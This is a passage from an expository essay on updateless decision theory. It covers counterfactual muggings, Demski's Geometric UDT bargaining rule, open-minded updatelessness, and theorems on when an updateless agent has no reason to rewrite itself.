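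The rule depends on how Omega phrases the question. If Omega takes months to specify the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one" and so on, the agent has time to calculate the digit and may refuse.

Ordinary logical inductors can't answer such queries one at a time, because their traders can use any price and the market therefore has to compute all its prices together. Diffractor proposes sorting statements by length onto the floors of an infinite hotel. Traders on a given floor can use only prices from that floor and below, from the same day or earlier, and must bring their money up from the floor below. Each price then depends on only finitely many others. Diffractor reports that further technical obstacles remain.

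This consistency loses the agent money when Omega reuses a digit. Demski suggests this version to readers who would pay forever in the one-coin mugging, hoping the other branch will seem less real to them. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* notes that the agent might learn the digit by itself after 1,000 days. An agent that is updateless about both keeps paying after that.

#### Keep the prior about physics, learn mathematics

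Kosoy argues for this approach by noting that traps can make experiments in the physical world irreversible. An agent can run computations as thought experiments without that danger if it can ignore their side effects. With enough computing power, it can therefore learn computable mathematics, and its plans then approach the best ones under its prior about the physical world.

Kosoy develops this view in Formal Computational Realism, which she previously called infra-Bayesian physicalism. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel use hypotheses that cover computations and physical states together. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), the underlying idea is that a thing exists if a particular computation runs somewhere in the universe.

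Let τ be the computing time that the agent has for learning before it acts. For each τ, let L(τ) be the agent's expected loss and L∗(τ) the lowest expected loss it could get by switching policy at that τ, with its behavior at smaller values unchanged. Leaving out a factor for the probability that the agent exists, Kosoy's no-regret criterion requires

(1/N) × Σ [L(τ) − L∗(τ)] ≤ ε(N), summed over τ from 0 to N − 1,

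where ε(N) tends to 0 as N grows. This must hold for every hypothesis about mathematics in the agent's class.

Kosoy expects an agent that meets this criterion to reject a repeated mugging that always uses the same digit, but to accept one that uses a new digit each time, for a suitable definition of "new", or one that changes digits every k rounds. Roughly, the agent can learn a single digit, after which every further payment adds to its regret, but each new digit is one it hasn't learned yet. Demski wanted this behavior from a learning agent, and Kosoy suggests it arguably resolves the conflict between learning and keeping to a prior.

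She has not yet proved that the criterion implies something like Eventual Learning, or worked out exactly when such an agent would start acting as an updateless agent should. The resolution also seems to work only for mathematical facts, since such an agent would still fail Demski's learning criterion in the one-coin mugging.

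## Weighting hypotheses by bargaining

A UDT agent accepts a loss in one branch whenever the gain in another is larger, with both weighted by the prior, no matter how much it has already given up in the losing branch. Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical inductors, and Diffractor each suggested to Demski that an agent could instead treat its hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The agent would work out how well each policy does under each hypothesis, then apply a rule for sharing the gains among the hypotheses.

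### Five muggings with $500

In a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski gives an example in which the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times about the same coin, with the usual stakes. Demski looks for the number of payments that maximizes the product of the agent's final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails. The last column, which is not in the footnote, gives expected wealth at even odds.

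| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

UDT pays all five times, but the product is highest at two payments. A third payment would raise wealth on heads by about half and cut wealth on tails by a third, which would lower the product slightly.

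The mathematician John Nash proposed this kind of rule in 1950 for people who can all gain from an agreement. His solution picks the agreement with the highest product of the parties' gains, each measured from a fallback, which is what that party would have without an agreement. Demski assumes a fallback of $0 in both branches, so each branch's gain is its final wealth.

Under this rule, how willing the agent is to pay depends on how much money it has left. If Omega kept coming back forever, the agent would give up about half its money and then refuse to pay more. If it started with $10,000, it would pay about fifty times.

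The result here depends heavily on the zero fallback, even though nobody in the story threatens to take the agent's $500. If the fallback is instead to refuse every time, the tails branch has $500 without any agreement, and every payment leaves it with less. Demski concedes that bargaining is hard to apply to counterfactual mugging because the branch that benefits has nothing to offer the branch that pays. He asks the reader to imagine that the payments belong to some larger bargain.

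### Geometric UDT

Demski's later post, *Geometric UDT* (2025), turns the idea into a definite rule. It starts with a prior divided into hypotheses. Let V(π, H) be the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis H is true, and let β be the fallback policy. The agent follows the policy π that maximizes

the product, over all hypotheses H, of [ V(π, H) − V(β, H) ].

The fallback β is whatever an updateful agent would do. The agent could maximize expected utility under its updated beliefs, or sample a hypothesis from those beliefs and act on it, as in Thompson sampling. Either way, a hypothesis influences the fallback more as the evidence for it grows.

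This fallback is meant to guarantee that, whichever hypothesis is true, the agent expects to do at least as well as if it had been updateful. UDT doesn't guarantee this, because it will accept losing everything under one hypothesis if it gains enough under the others. Demski intends the rule as an explicit model of some ideas from open-minded updatelessness, which allows an agent's prior to change. The LessWrong topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists it.

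Nash's product also doesn't depend on the units of utility. Multiplying every payoff under one hypothesis by a million scales every policy's product by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. A hypothesis therefore can't gain influence just by containing enormous rewards, as it can in UDT.

### Puppies and rainbows

In Demski's main example, people are about to build a superintelligent AI but don't know exactly what humans value. They have narrowed it down to puppies or rainbows, at even odds. In Rainbow World, where humans value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe full of puppies is worth nothing. In Puppy World, where humans value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and a universe full of rainbows is worth nothing. The AI can tell which world it is in within three seconds of starting up.

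In the first version, people's values stop at their own world. A policy of always making rainbows is worth ½ × 100 = 50, and always making puppies is worth 45. Making whatever the humans in each world value is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95,

so UDT chooses to do that. It never updates its prior, but it acts on what it learns about humans.

In the second version, the values are "nosy neighbors" (Diffractor's term), so someone who values rainbows wants them just as much in Puppy World. The table gives each policy's value under each hypothesis, counting what the AI makes in both worlds.

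| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans value in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now always makes rainbows, which gives an expected value of 100 instead of 95. It does so even in Puppy World, where it knows that humans want puppies.

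According to Demski, one world can contain facts about another, so a utility function can depend on what happens in worlds that don't exist. Someone in Puppy World might run a detailed simulation of Rainbow World, or mathematics might contain a good enough description of it. A person who cares what happens to puppy-like patterns in an abstract mathematical system, whether or not anyone runs it on a computer, already has values of this kind. Human values may well be nosy, so Demski doesn't want to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero.

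Beliefs can have the same effect without nosy values. Omega might simulate Rainbow World from inside Puppy World and create or destroy puppies according to what the AI does in the simulation. Demski thinks the whole example could be recast as uncertainty about which prior is correct.

Geometric UDT finds no joint gain in the nosy version. Its fallback is to make what humans value in each world, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Suppose another policy makes rainbows with probability a in Rainbow World and b in Puppy World, and puppies otherwise. The product of the gains is

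100 × (a + b − 1) × 90 × (1 − a − b) = −9,000 × (a + b − 1)².

This product is never positive, because every extra rainbow means one fewer puppy somewhere. The highest possible product is zero, which the fallback achieves, so the AI can go on making puppies in Puppy World. However, making rainbows for puppy lovers and puppies for rainbow lovers also scores zero, so the AI needs a further rule to avoid doing that, such as keeping the fallback in a tie.

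Joint gains appear if values have diminishing returns. Suppose the value of rainbows in each world grows with the square root of the share of resources the AI spends on them, and likewise for puppies. Splitting resources evenly in both worlds is then worth about 141 under the rainbow hypothesis and 127 under the puppy hypothesis, instead of 100 and 90. Geometric UDT chooses this split. But the AI then makes the same mixture in both worlds, whatever it learns about humans. The guarantee covers each hypothesis's expected utility across both worlds, and doesn't ensure that the agent acts on the evidence.

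### If the values really are nosy

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* argued that always making rainbows is the right answer in the second version. If neither hypothesis's utility depends on which world the AI is in, the AI gains nothing by finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

Demski replied that the answer depends on what the 50 percent means. If it describes the preferences themselves, half for puppies and half for rainbows, he agrees that the AI should make rainbows. If it describes people's uncertainty about what they truly value, he thinks the AI should ideally maximize their true values, whichever those are. He considers Geometric UDT a good approximation of that, provided the AI learns values well. The commenter answered that making both hypotheses nosy seems to remove the difference between the two readings.

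Demski then said the disagreement was about whether one should always maximize one's own estimate of expected utility, or sometimes take an action one knows to be better by one's true values without knowing what those values are. He called his side somewhat frequentist because he assumes that true values exist and looks for guarantees about them. In his view, people know that Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are.

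That claim is too strong. If humans do in fact value rainbows, always making them is worth 200, but Geometric UDT gets only 100. Its guarantee is relative to the updateful policy, and in this example it does no better than that policy. Demski is more convincing when he calls an all-rainbow universe an avoidable catastrophe for people who love puppies. That is a reason to be cautious about leaving one hypothesis with nothing, but someone who accepts it has to give up some expected value, which in this example is 5 out of 100.

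### How one divides the prior

*Geometric UDT* starts from a prior already divided into hypotheses, and how it is divided can determine whether the agent pays in a single counterfactual mugging. The updateful fallback is to refuse to pay, which is worth nothing whichever way the coin lands.

If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other, so the product is −1,000,000. Refusing gives a product of zero, which is higher, so the agent refuses. If there is instead a single hypothesis in which Omega tosses a fair coin, the product has only one factor. Paying has an expected gain of $4,950 over the fallback, so the agent pays.

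The difference is starker if Omega visits weekly for ten weeks and tosses a new coin each time. Suppose each of the 1,024 possible runs of heads and tails is a separate hypothesis. Always paying leaves the agent richer in 1,023 of them but costs it $1,000 in the run of ten tails, so the agent can't adopt that policy without making one hypothesis worse off. Starting to pay later doesn't help, because the coin may land tails in every week from the first payment onward, and in that run the agent never gets its money back. It therefore refuses every week, although paying every week was the best policy for an agent that put all the coins inside one hypothesis.

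At one extreme, the whole prior is a single hypothesis, so the product has one factor and Geometric UDT is the same as UDT. At the other, every complete history is its own hypothesis, and the agent never accepts a loss in one history for the sake of another. Since the probabilities are the same in both cases, how much the agent will sacrifice in one branch to benefit another no longer depends on the prior alone, as it did under UDT, but largely on how the prior is divided into hypotheses.

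A universal prior has no preferred division into hypotheses. Solomonoff's prior, for instance, can be written as a mixture of deterministic programs or as a mixture of probability models. Deterministic programs put a coin's landing heads and its landing tails in separate hypotheses, while a single probability model can include both outcomes.

Demski suggests adjusting each hypothesis's weight for its probability, which would make the result depend less on the division. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, analyze a rule of this kind for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They raise each theory's gain to the power of its credence, p, and multiply the results.

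For example, suppose a fixed sum is split between two hypotheses, with a share x going to the first and 1 − x to the second. Without exponents, the product x × (1 − x) is highest at an even split. Listing the first hypothesis twice changes the product to x² × (1 − x), which raises that hypothesis's share to two thirds. With exponents of ¼, ¼ and ½, the split stays even, because the two copies together have the same weight as the original.

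This protects only against splitting a hypothesis into identical copies. Heads and tails are not copies, because paying helps one and hurts the other. Under the updateful fallback, no exponent can make up for a loss to any hypothesis, however improbable.

The choice of fallback matters for Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward updateful behavior on Earth. Demski asked in 2024 whether bargaining could justify mostly ignoring such worlds as "too greedy". It can if every hypothesis has a fallback of zero. If Lizard World has credence p, the weighted product is then highest when the agent commits to paying Omega with probability 1 − p, whatever the size of the lizards' reward. But if the fallback is the updateful policy, it already earns the lizards' full reward. Any chance of paying Omega would leave the Lizard World hypothesis worse off than its fallback, so the agent refuses to pay.

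Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found no natural choice of fallback for moral theories either. When people bargain, the fallback is what would happen if negotiations failed, but theories bargain only metaphorically, so nothing corresponds to a failed negotiation. The options they consider include each theory's worst available result and a lottery that selects each theory's top-ranked option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory.

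### What goes into one bargain

The agent's choices can also depend on whether it settles its decisions separately or together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny is evenly split between two moral theories. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. On the first theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. On the second, helping the homeless is slightly better, and letting two die is much better. If Jenny applies the rule to each question separately, she tosses a coin both times. If she applies it to both together, she lets two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under each theory.

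The same thing can happen with muggings. Suppose Omega plays two games on one coin toss. The first is the usual mugging, and in the second the agent pays on heads to receive the money on tails. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, an agent that considers one game at a time refuses in both, because each game loses money in one branch. An agent that considers them together pays in both, because it then gains $9,900 in each branch. This is the sort of larger bargain Demski had in mind, but it requires a second game that favors the branch that loses in the first.

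An ideal UDT agent chooses its whole policy at once, so in principle it would settle everything in one bargain. A bounded agent has to consider smaller problems, and its answers then depend on how it groups them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give this as one of two main reasons for tentatively preferring a version of expected value to bargaining. The other is that bargaining avoids the wrong kind of risk. For example, when two people's favorite charities compete for a fixed sum, tossing a coin for all of it can be as good under the bargaining rule as dividing it.

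### The fair prior

Demski argues that Geometric UDT is still a form of UDT because the policy it picks maximizes expected utility under some prior. He calls this the "fair" prior, to distinguish it from the honest prior that represents the agent's actual beliefs. The argument relies on complete class theorems, which he explains in an earlier post, *Complete Class*.

The simplest such theorem is that, with finitely many possible worlds, every Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy under some prior over those worlds. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better in one world without doing worse in another.

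With two worlds, a graph shows why. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in the two worlds. Because the agent can randomize, it can also reach every point on the line segment between any two policies, so the points it can reach form a convex shape. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the edge of this shape, and some straight line passes through its point with the whole shape on one side. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of the two worlds, and scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives the prior.

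The agent must be able to randomize, because otherwise a Pareto-optimal action might not be the best under any prior. Demski's example has three actions, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in the two worlds. The first is Pareto-optimal, since neither of the others beats it in both worlds, but under every prior one of the others has a higher expected value. If the agent can toss a coin between the other two, it expects 5.5 in each world, so the first action is no longer Pareto-optimal.

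For the nosy puppies and rainbows, the fair prior gives rainbows a weight of 9/19 and puppies 10/19. All four policies in the table are then worth about 94.7, including making what humans value in each world and always making rainbows. UDT with the fair prior may therefore make the same choice as Geometric UDT, but it has no reason to prefer it. A slight shift in weight toward either rainbows or puppies would lead UDT to always make that one.

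The five muggings give the same kind of tie. Paying exactly twice is optimal under only one prior, which gives heads a probability of 1/101. Each payment then has an expected value of zero, so any number of payments from none to five is equally good. The theorem guarantees a prior under which the chosen policy is optimal, but the bargain is still needed to select that policy from those tied with it.

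Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, raises a related difficulty for Nash's solution. Suppose an arbitrator must give one indivisible object to one of two people. Nash's solution selects a coin toss over giving the object to either person outright. An expected-utility maximizer values the coin toss at the average of the two direct awards, so it can't prefer the toss to both. Demski describes Geometric UDT as satisfying the standard axioms of expected utility. The policy that Geometric UDT selects can satisfy those axioms, but Peitler's example shows that the rule for selecting the policy need not maximize expected utility.

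Demski admits he chose Nash's solution mostly out of habit. Peitler replaces Nash's product with a sum. His rule scales each party's utility so that its fallback is 0 and its best outcome is 1, then adds the results. In the five muggings, with the fallback at $0, refusing every time scores about 1.01 and paying every time scores 1, so the agent never pays.

Using a fair prior to make ordinary UDT learn has two problems. The first appears in the one-coin mugging with heads and tails as separate hypotheses. Geometric UDT refuses to pay there, and refusing is optimal for ordinary UDT under any prior that gives heads a probability of at most 1/101. Refusing forever is then optimal both before and after the agent sees tails, so the learning criterion holds. But the agent has to give a coin it believes to be fair less than a 1 percent chance of landing heads. If it treated fresh coins the same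 way, it would never prefer paying Omega to refusing, and it would fail the richness condition. The second problem is that the agent has to solve the bargain before it can find the fair weights, so it can't use them as its initial prior.

### Hypotheses that block every gain

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* pointed out that the product of two losses is positive. In the nosy example, an AI that made neither puppies nor rainbows would lose 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other, for a product of 9,000. The fallback's product is zero, so making neither scores higher. The commenter thought this problem could easily be ruled out by assumption. Nash's solution normally excludes agreements that leave any party below the fallback, and Peitler includes this restriction in his definition of a bargaining problem.

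Opposed hypotheses cause more trouble. Suppose a change of policy would help under 98 hypotheses, and two others have exactly opposite utility functions. Whatever one of the two gains, the other loses, so if neither is to lose, both must gain zero. This makes the product of all the gains zero, and the agent is indifferent between the improvement and the fallback. Demski lists this as a weakness of the proposal. A single hypothesis under which the agent's actions make no difference has the same effect, since its gain is always zero.

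One could repair this by first excluding every policy that does worse than the fallback under some hypothesis, and then multiplying the gains only for hypotheses that can still gain. With fresh coins, an agent using this rule can learn. Suppose its two hypotheses are Omega and the No-mega who tosses coins and, on heads, pays those who would have refused. An updateful agent always refuses, so it collects everything No-mega offers. The best policy that gives up none of this money is to refuse until the first heads, then start paying if no money arrives. From then on, the agent earns an average of $4,950 a week from Omega, and it loses nothing if the visitor is No-mega.

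A broader prior undoes this. If the prior also includes a visitor who pays nobody on the first heads and then behaves like No-mega, the agent would lose money by paying this visitor after the first heads, so it has to wait for the second. The same problem arises for every number n, with a visitor who pays nobody on the first n heads and then behaves like No-mega. Each of these visitors has a short program, so a universal prior contains them all. However many times heads has come up without a payout, one of them fits the evidence and is about to start rewarding refusal. Its probability doesn't matter, because the restriction forbids doing worse than the updateful policy under any hypothesis. So if each visitor is a separate hypothesis, the agent never pays Omega.

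Demski anticipates the most extreme form of this failure. If every utility function in the prior has an exact opposite, any change of policy that helps one hurts another, so Pareto-optimality excludes nothing. He expects this to be common with machine-learning methods, which tend to use very broad classes of hypotheses. He tentatively proposes requiring Pareto-optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. For the muggings, the coalition would have to include Omega and exclude the visitors who later start rewarding refusal, and it would have to be chosen before the agent has met any of them.

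## Letting the prior change: open-minded updatelessness and self-modification

UDT and Geometric UDT both need someone to choose good hypotheses before the agent has met anyone. Other proposals let the agent correct its prior later, but its earlier self may regard the correction as a mistake and try to prevent it.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a 2023 post by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, is about agents that have overlooked a possibility altogether, like a player who discovers one of the rules halfway through a board game. The agent's prior gave the new possibility no probability to condition on, so the agent can't handle the discovery by updating and has to write a new prior.

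A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. Sometimes it can't, for example if the new rule forbids the plan's next move. An open-minded updateless agent asks what prior it should have started with, had it known then of every possibility it knows of now. It then follows the best policy under that prior among those consistent with its past actions.

The post illustrates this with a game of Chicken, in which Alice and an opponent drive toward each other and each can swerve or keep going. The opponent moves first, after predicting perfectly how Alice will respond. She gets 0 if she keeps going and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent keeps going, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy seems to be to keep going whatever happens, because the opponent will foresee this and swerve. But she has never considered a "crazy" opponent who keeps going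 regardless.

Now the opponent keeps going, and it occurs to her that the opponent might be crazy. Let p be the prior probability she thinks she should have given to this. A policy of never swerving is worth −10p, while swerving when the opponent doesn't is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 1/10.

A normal opponent can exploit this by not swerving, just to make Alice consider that an opponent might be crazy. Alice then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against the same opponent. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow the best policy. If Alice gives the two types of opponent even odds, for example, her expected payoff is −5 if she refuses to be exploited and −1 if she swerves.

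Macé and colleagues leave open how the agent should choose its new prior. One existing rule, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses but doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. Critics add that a discovery can be evidence about the old hypotheses. Macé and colleagues would also like agents to be able to revise their priors after philosophical reflection, for instance when they find a better principle for choosing priors.

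Discovering new possibilities does little to help with the muggings. In the one-coin game, the agent always knew the coin could land tails, so it has discovered nothing and pays forever. A universal prior already contains Lizard World, so an agent with that prior has nothing to discover there either. With a narrower prior, a discovery can make matters worse. An agent with the textbook prior pays Omega until it thinks of No-mega, who rewards agents that would refuse Omega. If it then decides it should have given the two even odds, it starts refusing Omega.

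Reflection is more promising because an agent might conclude that the lizards never deserved so much weight. But it would need a reason other than finding itself on Earth. Otherwise, it would just be updating on its observations.

Demski defines the term more loosely on LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited in May 2026), where it covers theories that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Eventual Learning fits this definition.

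### Following Eventual Learning

Suppose an agent follows Eventual Learning with f(t) = ⌊t/10⌋, so that in week t it has updated on the first tenth of its observations. In the one-coin mugging, it pays for nine weeks. In week 10 it updates on the first week's tails and never pays again.

With a fresh coin every week, this agent always pays, because it never updates on a coin in the week of the toss. It also learns to ignore the lizards. In the earlier example, Earth and Lizard World start at even odds, and each day of evidence multiplies the amount of money needed to influence the agent by ten. Suppose the lizards offer $1 billion for refusing a one-off mugging. If t now counts days, the agent updates on its sixth observation on day 60, and $1 billion is no longer enough. The agent therefore refuses Omega before day 60 and pays from then on.

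Eventual Learning requires only that f grow without bound, so f can grow quickly or slowly. Suppose Omega tosses a coin one week, it lands tails, and Omega asks for $100 that week and every week after. The table shows how many times the agent pays.

| Rule for f(t) | Tossed in week 1 | Tossed in week 10 | Tossed in week 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t − 52, or 0 if that is negative | 52 | 52 | 52 |
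| ⌊t/10⌋ | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| ⌊√t⌋ | 0 | 90 | 9,900 |

A fixed delay makes the agent equally patient with every coin. With the last two rules, the agent becomes more patient as it ages, and it can lose a lot on a coin tossed late in its life. Demski's principle gives no reason to prefer any of these rules over the others.

### What the earlier self would do

Demski's imaginary critic also objects that an updating agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning its earlier self disagrees with what its later self will do. In the one-coin game, the earlier self expects to lose $4,950 from each refusal. If f(t) = ⌊t/10⌋ and the agent discounts money by a factor of 0.999 a week, the refusals from week 10 onward cost it about $4.9 million in total, in expectation. Before the toss, it would give up almost that much to bind its later self to keep paying.

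The agent still has this incentive after the toss. For the first nine weeks, it has seen tails but acts on its original prior, so it would want a device that forced it to pay forever. If it can build one during that time, it will never stop paying, and following Eventual Learning will have made no difference.

An open-minded agent could also have reasons to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues list three: closed-mindedness may take less computation, the agent may fear acquiring beliefs or preferences it doesn't endorse now, or others may treat it differently, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to predict and so makes a more effective commitment.

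With fresh coins, Eventual Learning gives the agent no such incentive, because its later selves do what its earlier self wants. But in Lizard World, the earlier self would want to stop its later selves from ever paying Omega, since paying forfeits an even chance of $1 billion. Anyone who thinks the agent should eventually ignore the lizards must therefore accept that the earlier self can be wrong to constrain its later selves.

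Demski's main answer to the critic is that the earlier self has a good reason to bind its successor only if the earlier self's prior is good, and an agent that starts with a broad prior shouldn't trust that prior enough to do so. The critic replies that an agent has nothing to trust except its own prior. He cites the philosopher Ben Levinstein's work on agents that rate beliefs by how much they expect those beliefs to help with later decisions. Such agents tend to rate their own beliefs highest.

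Demski points out that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write down in full. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain, and Bob has seen the radar. She doesn't know his forecast, but she expects it to be either 10 or 90 percent, and she would rather plan her day around it than around her own estimate. Her trust in Bob takes the form of the reflection principle:

P_A( X | P_B(X) = y ) = y.

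If Alice learned that Bob gives X a probability of y, she would give X the same probability. An agent can trust its later beliefs in the same way without knowing what they will be.

This is a good reply to the claim that every agent must rate its present beliefs highest, but it doesn't remove the disagreement in the one-coin game. The earlier self accepts that its successor will know more about the coin. It objects to the successor acting on that knowledge, because doing so forfeits the $10,000 payouts in the heads branch.

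### Choosing a prior for a machine

In Demski's other argument, designers know exactly what humans value and can build a machine that runs UDT, but they still have to choose its prior. The critic advises against a broad prior, because the machine would make sacrifices for worlds that humans don't believe in. He recommends giving it the human prior, though nobody knows exactly what that is.

Suppose the designers have narrowed the choice of prior to two candidates, P and Q, at even odds, and the machine will be able to work out which is right. Suppose acting on a half-and-half mixture would be catastrophic by P's standards. The critic agrees that the machine should then learn which prior is right and drop the other. Demski thinks the critic has thereby conceded the main point, because people who choose a prior for themselves are in the same position. They are still working out which prior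 they endorse, so they shouldn't commit permanently to their first attempt.

A commenter couldn't see why UDT would fail here, and gave an example with two envelopes. One contains $100, the other costs whoever opens it $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. With no special rule for learning, a machine running UDT does the computation and opens the $100 envelope. If it doesn't have time, it opens neither, because opening one at random is worth −$4,950 on average.

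Demski answered that UDT learns in such cases only if what the machine does under one hypothesis doesn't matter under the other. The lizards can illustrate this. Suppose P says the machine is certainly on Earth, and Q gives even odds to Earth and to Lizard World, where the lizards pay $1 million for refusing a one-off mugging. If the lizards care only about what the machine would do after learning that Q is right, its best policy is to pay Omega if it learns P and refuse if it learns Q. This is worth

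½ × $4,950 + ½ × ½ × $1,000,000 = $252,475.

If the lizards insist that the machine refuse no matter what it learns, that policy is worth $2,475, while always refusing is worth $250,000. So the machine refuses Omega even after learning that humans hold P, under which lizards don't exist.

Designers who hold P without knowing it would regret building this machine. They would do better with a machine that first works out which prior is right and then follows UDT with it. That machine would still pay Omega after seeing tails, because it would update only about the choice between P and Q. Demski's argument therefore supports this kind of partial updating. The argument works for designers because they don't endorse the mixture as a final guide to action. A machine that endorses the mixture as its own prior has no such reason to abandon it, and the change would be a loss when judged by that prior.

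The argument also assumes there is a fact about which prior is right. Demski accepts this, although he doesn't think coins have objective probabilities. He thinks that asking which prior to use with UDT requires some standard for judging priors besides accuracy.

### When UDT has no reason to rewrite itself

In 2024, Demski also told the critic that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT itself avoids self-modification. Demski and colleagues published several such theorems in March 2025. In their model, some actions rewrite the agent by fixing what it will do in other situations. Each of these actions has an ordinary lookalike that leaves the agent unchanged. A robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron, for example, can also pretend to. The effective policy eff(π) replaces every self-modification in π with its lookalike and adds the responses that the self-modification would have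 forced. An agent that follows eff(π) behaves exactly like one that follows π when viewed from the outside.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 relies on an assumption called Policy Fairness:

*If eff(π) = eff(ρ), then E[ u | π∗ = π ] = E[ u | π∗ = ρ ].*

In other words, the agent's payoff depends on what it does, not on whether it modified itself to do it. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because any such policy π has the same value as eff(π), which contains no self-modifications. In the one-coin game, a UDT agent therefore gains nothing by binding itself to pay, since it can get the same value by just paying. An agent that follows Eventual Learning does gain by binding itself, because its later self won't pay otherwise.

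The theorem holds for bad priors as well as good ones. If the prior gives Lizard World 50 percent weight, the agent refuses Omega, expects its later selves to refuse too, and sees no reason to change. All the expectations in the proof use the agent's own prior, so the proof can't show whether that prior is good.

A universal prior may not even satisfy Policy Fairness. It can include worlds that reward a robot for rewiring itself and give nothing for pretending, along with worlds that do the reverse. Unless these cancel exactly, the assumption fails. Demski had guessed that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Admitting only hypotheses in which the world responds to the effective policy could avoid the problem, but this would be another restriction on the prior.

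A commenter gave a less exotic reason why fairness might fail. A person's decision to program a machine to take some action probably resembles the decisions of other evolved beings. If a superintelligence chooses the same action a thousand years later, its decision may mostly resemble those of other superintelligences. If others respond to these resemblances, forcing a later action isn't equivalent to letting the later self choose it. Demski replied that some assumption has to exclude such cases, and that he would count it as a success if UDT chose its successor sensibly without such an assumption. The commenter agreed that the assumption would answer the objection but doubted that it usually holds in practice.

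Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for another reason. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy at once, so unlike UDT 1.0, it never has to trust a decision it will make later.

However, UDT 1.0 can have a good reason to rewrite itself. In the game with the red and green buttons, suppose an agent in the first round expects to press green in the second round with probability 0.2. Pressing green now is then worth $2, and pressing red is worth $4. Pressing green while rewriting itself to press green again is worth $10, so the agent rewrites itself.

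A second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each action in that policy at least as highly as the action it would otherwise take. Given this and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it doesn't get stuck with a poor combination of actions.

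In a third theorem, the agent reasons about its later choice. Suppose it could rewire its response to one other situation. Under a more detailed fairness assumption, rewiring is worth the same as taking the lookalike action now and giving the chosen response later, which can't be worth more than the best pair of actions for the two situations. If the agent expects its later self to do its part in the best pair, and rates that prospect at least as highly as the pair itself, then rewiring is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

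The argument works only if the agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0 and is certain that UDT 1.0 will pick the right half of the best pair. The agent must also judge the value of the later choice as well as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem covers only modifications that change a single response. Demski and colleagues expect future results to allow larger changes, but note that a learning agent can't find out whether a permanent change to infinitely many responses was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences.

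Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (Demski 2026) describes a follow-up paper, "Communication & Trust", in which any action could disrupt the agent's computation, replacing a special class of self-modifying actions with certain effects. Demski calls it an incremental improvement. An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that an agent that undervalues its later choice by at most ε can gain at most ε by rewriting itself. The note also argues that a learning agent's average gain from rewriting itself tends to zero, given further assumptions about how well its estimates come to match its rewards.

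None of this work identifies a good prior. Demski and colleagues themselves use the word "terrible" for the initial beliefs of an agent that is still working out its mathematics, because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. A UDT agent that kept those prices as its prior could satisfy the stability theorems and still act on nearly arbitrary beliefs.

In 2026, Demski described this dependence on the prior as a real drawback of UDT. UDT gives an agent the best procedure for a decision problem if the agent's probabilities match those in the problem. But no single procedure is best for all such problems, because the agent has to supply the prior itself. One remedy he suggests is to include a prior in the information available at each decision, alongside the agent's updated beliefs. The prior could then vary between decisions, which would be a form of open-minded updatelessness.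 His current research concerns agents that do update. According to his MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, he uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI, and studies when one should trust the other.

### Whether any rule can pick out the safe updates

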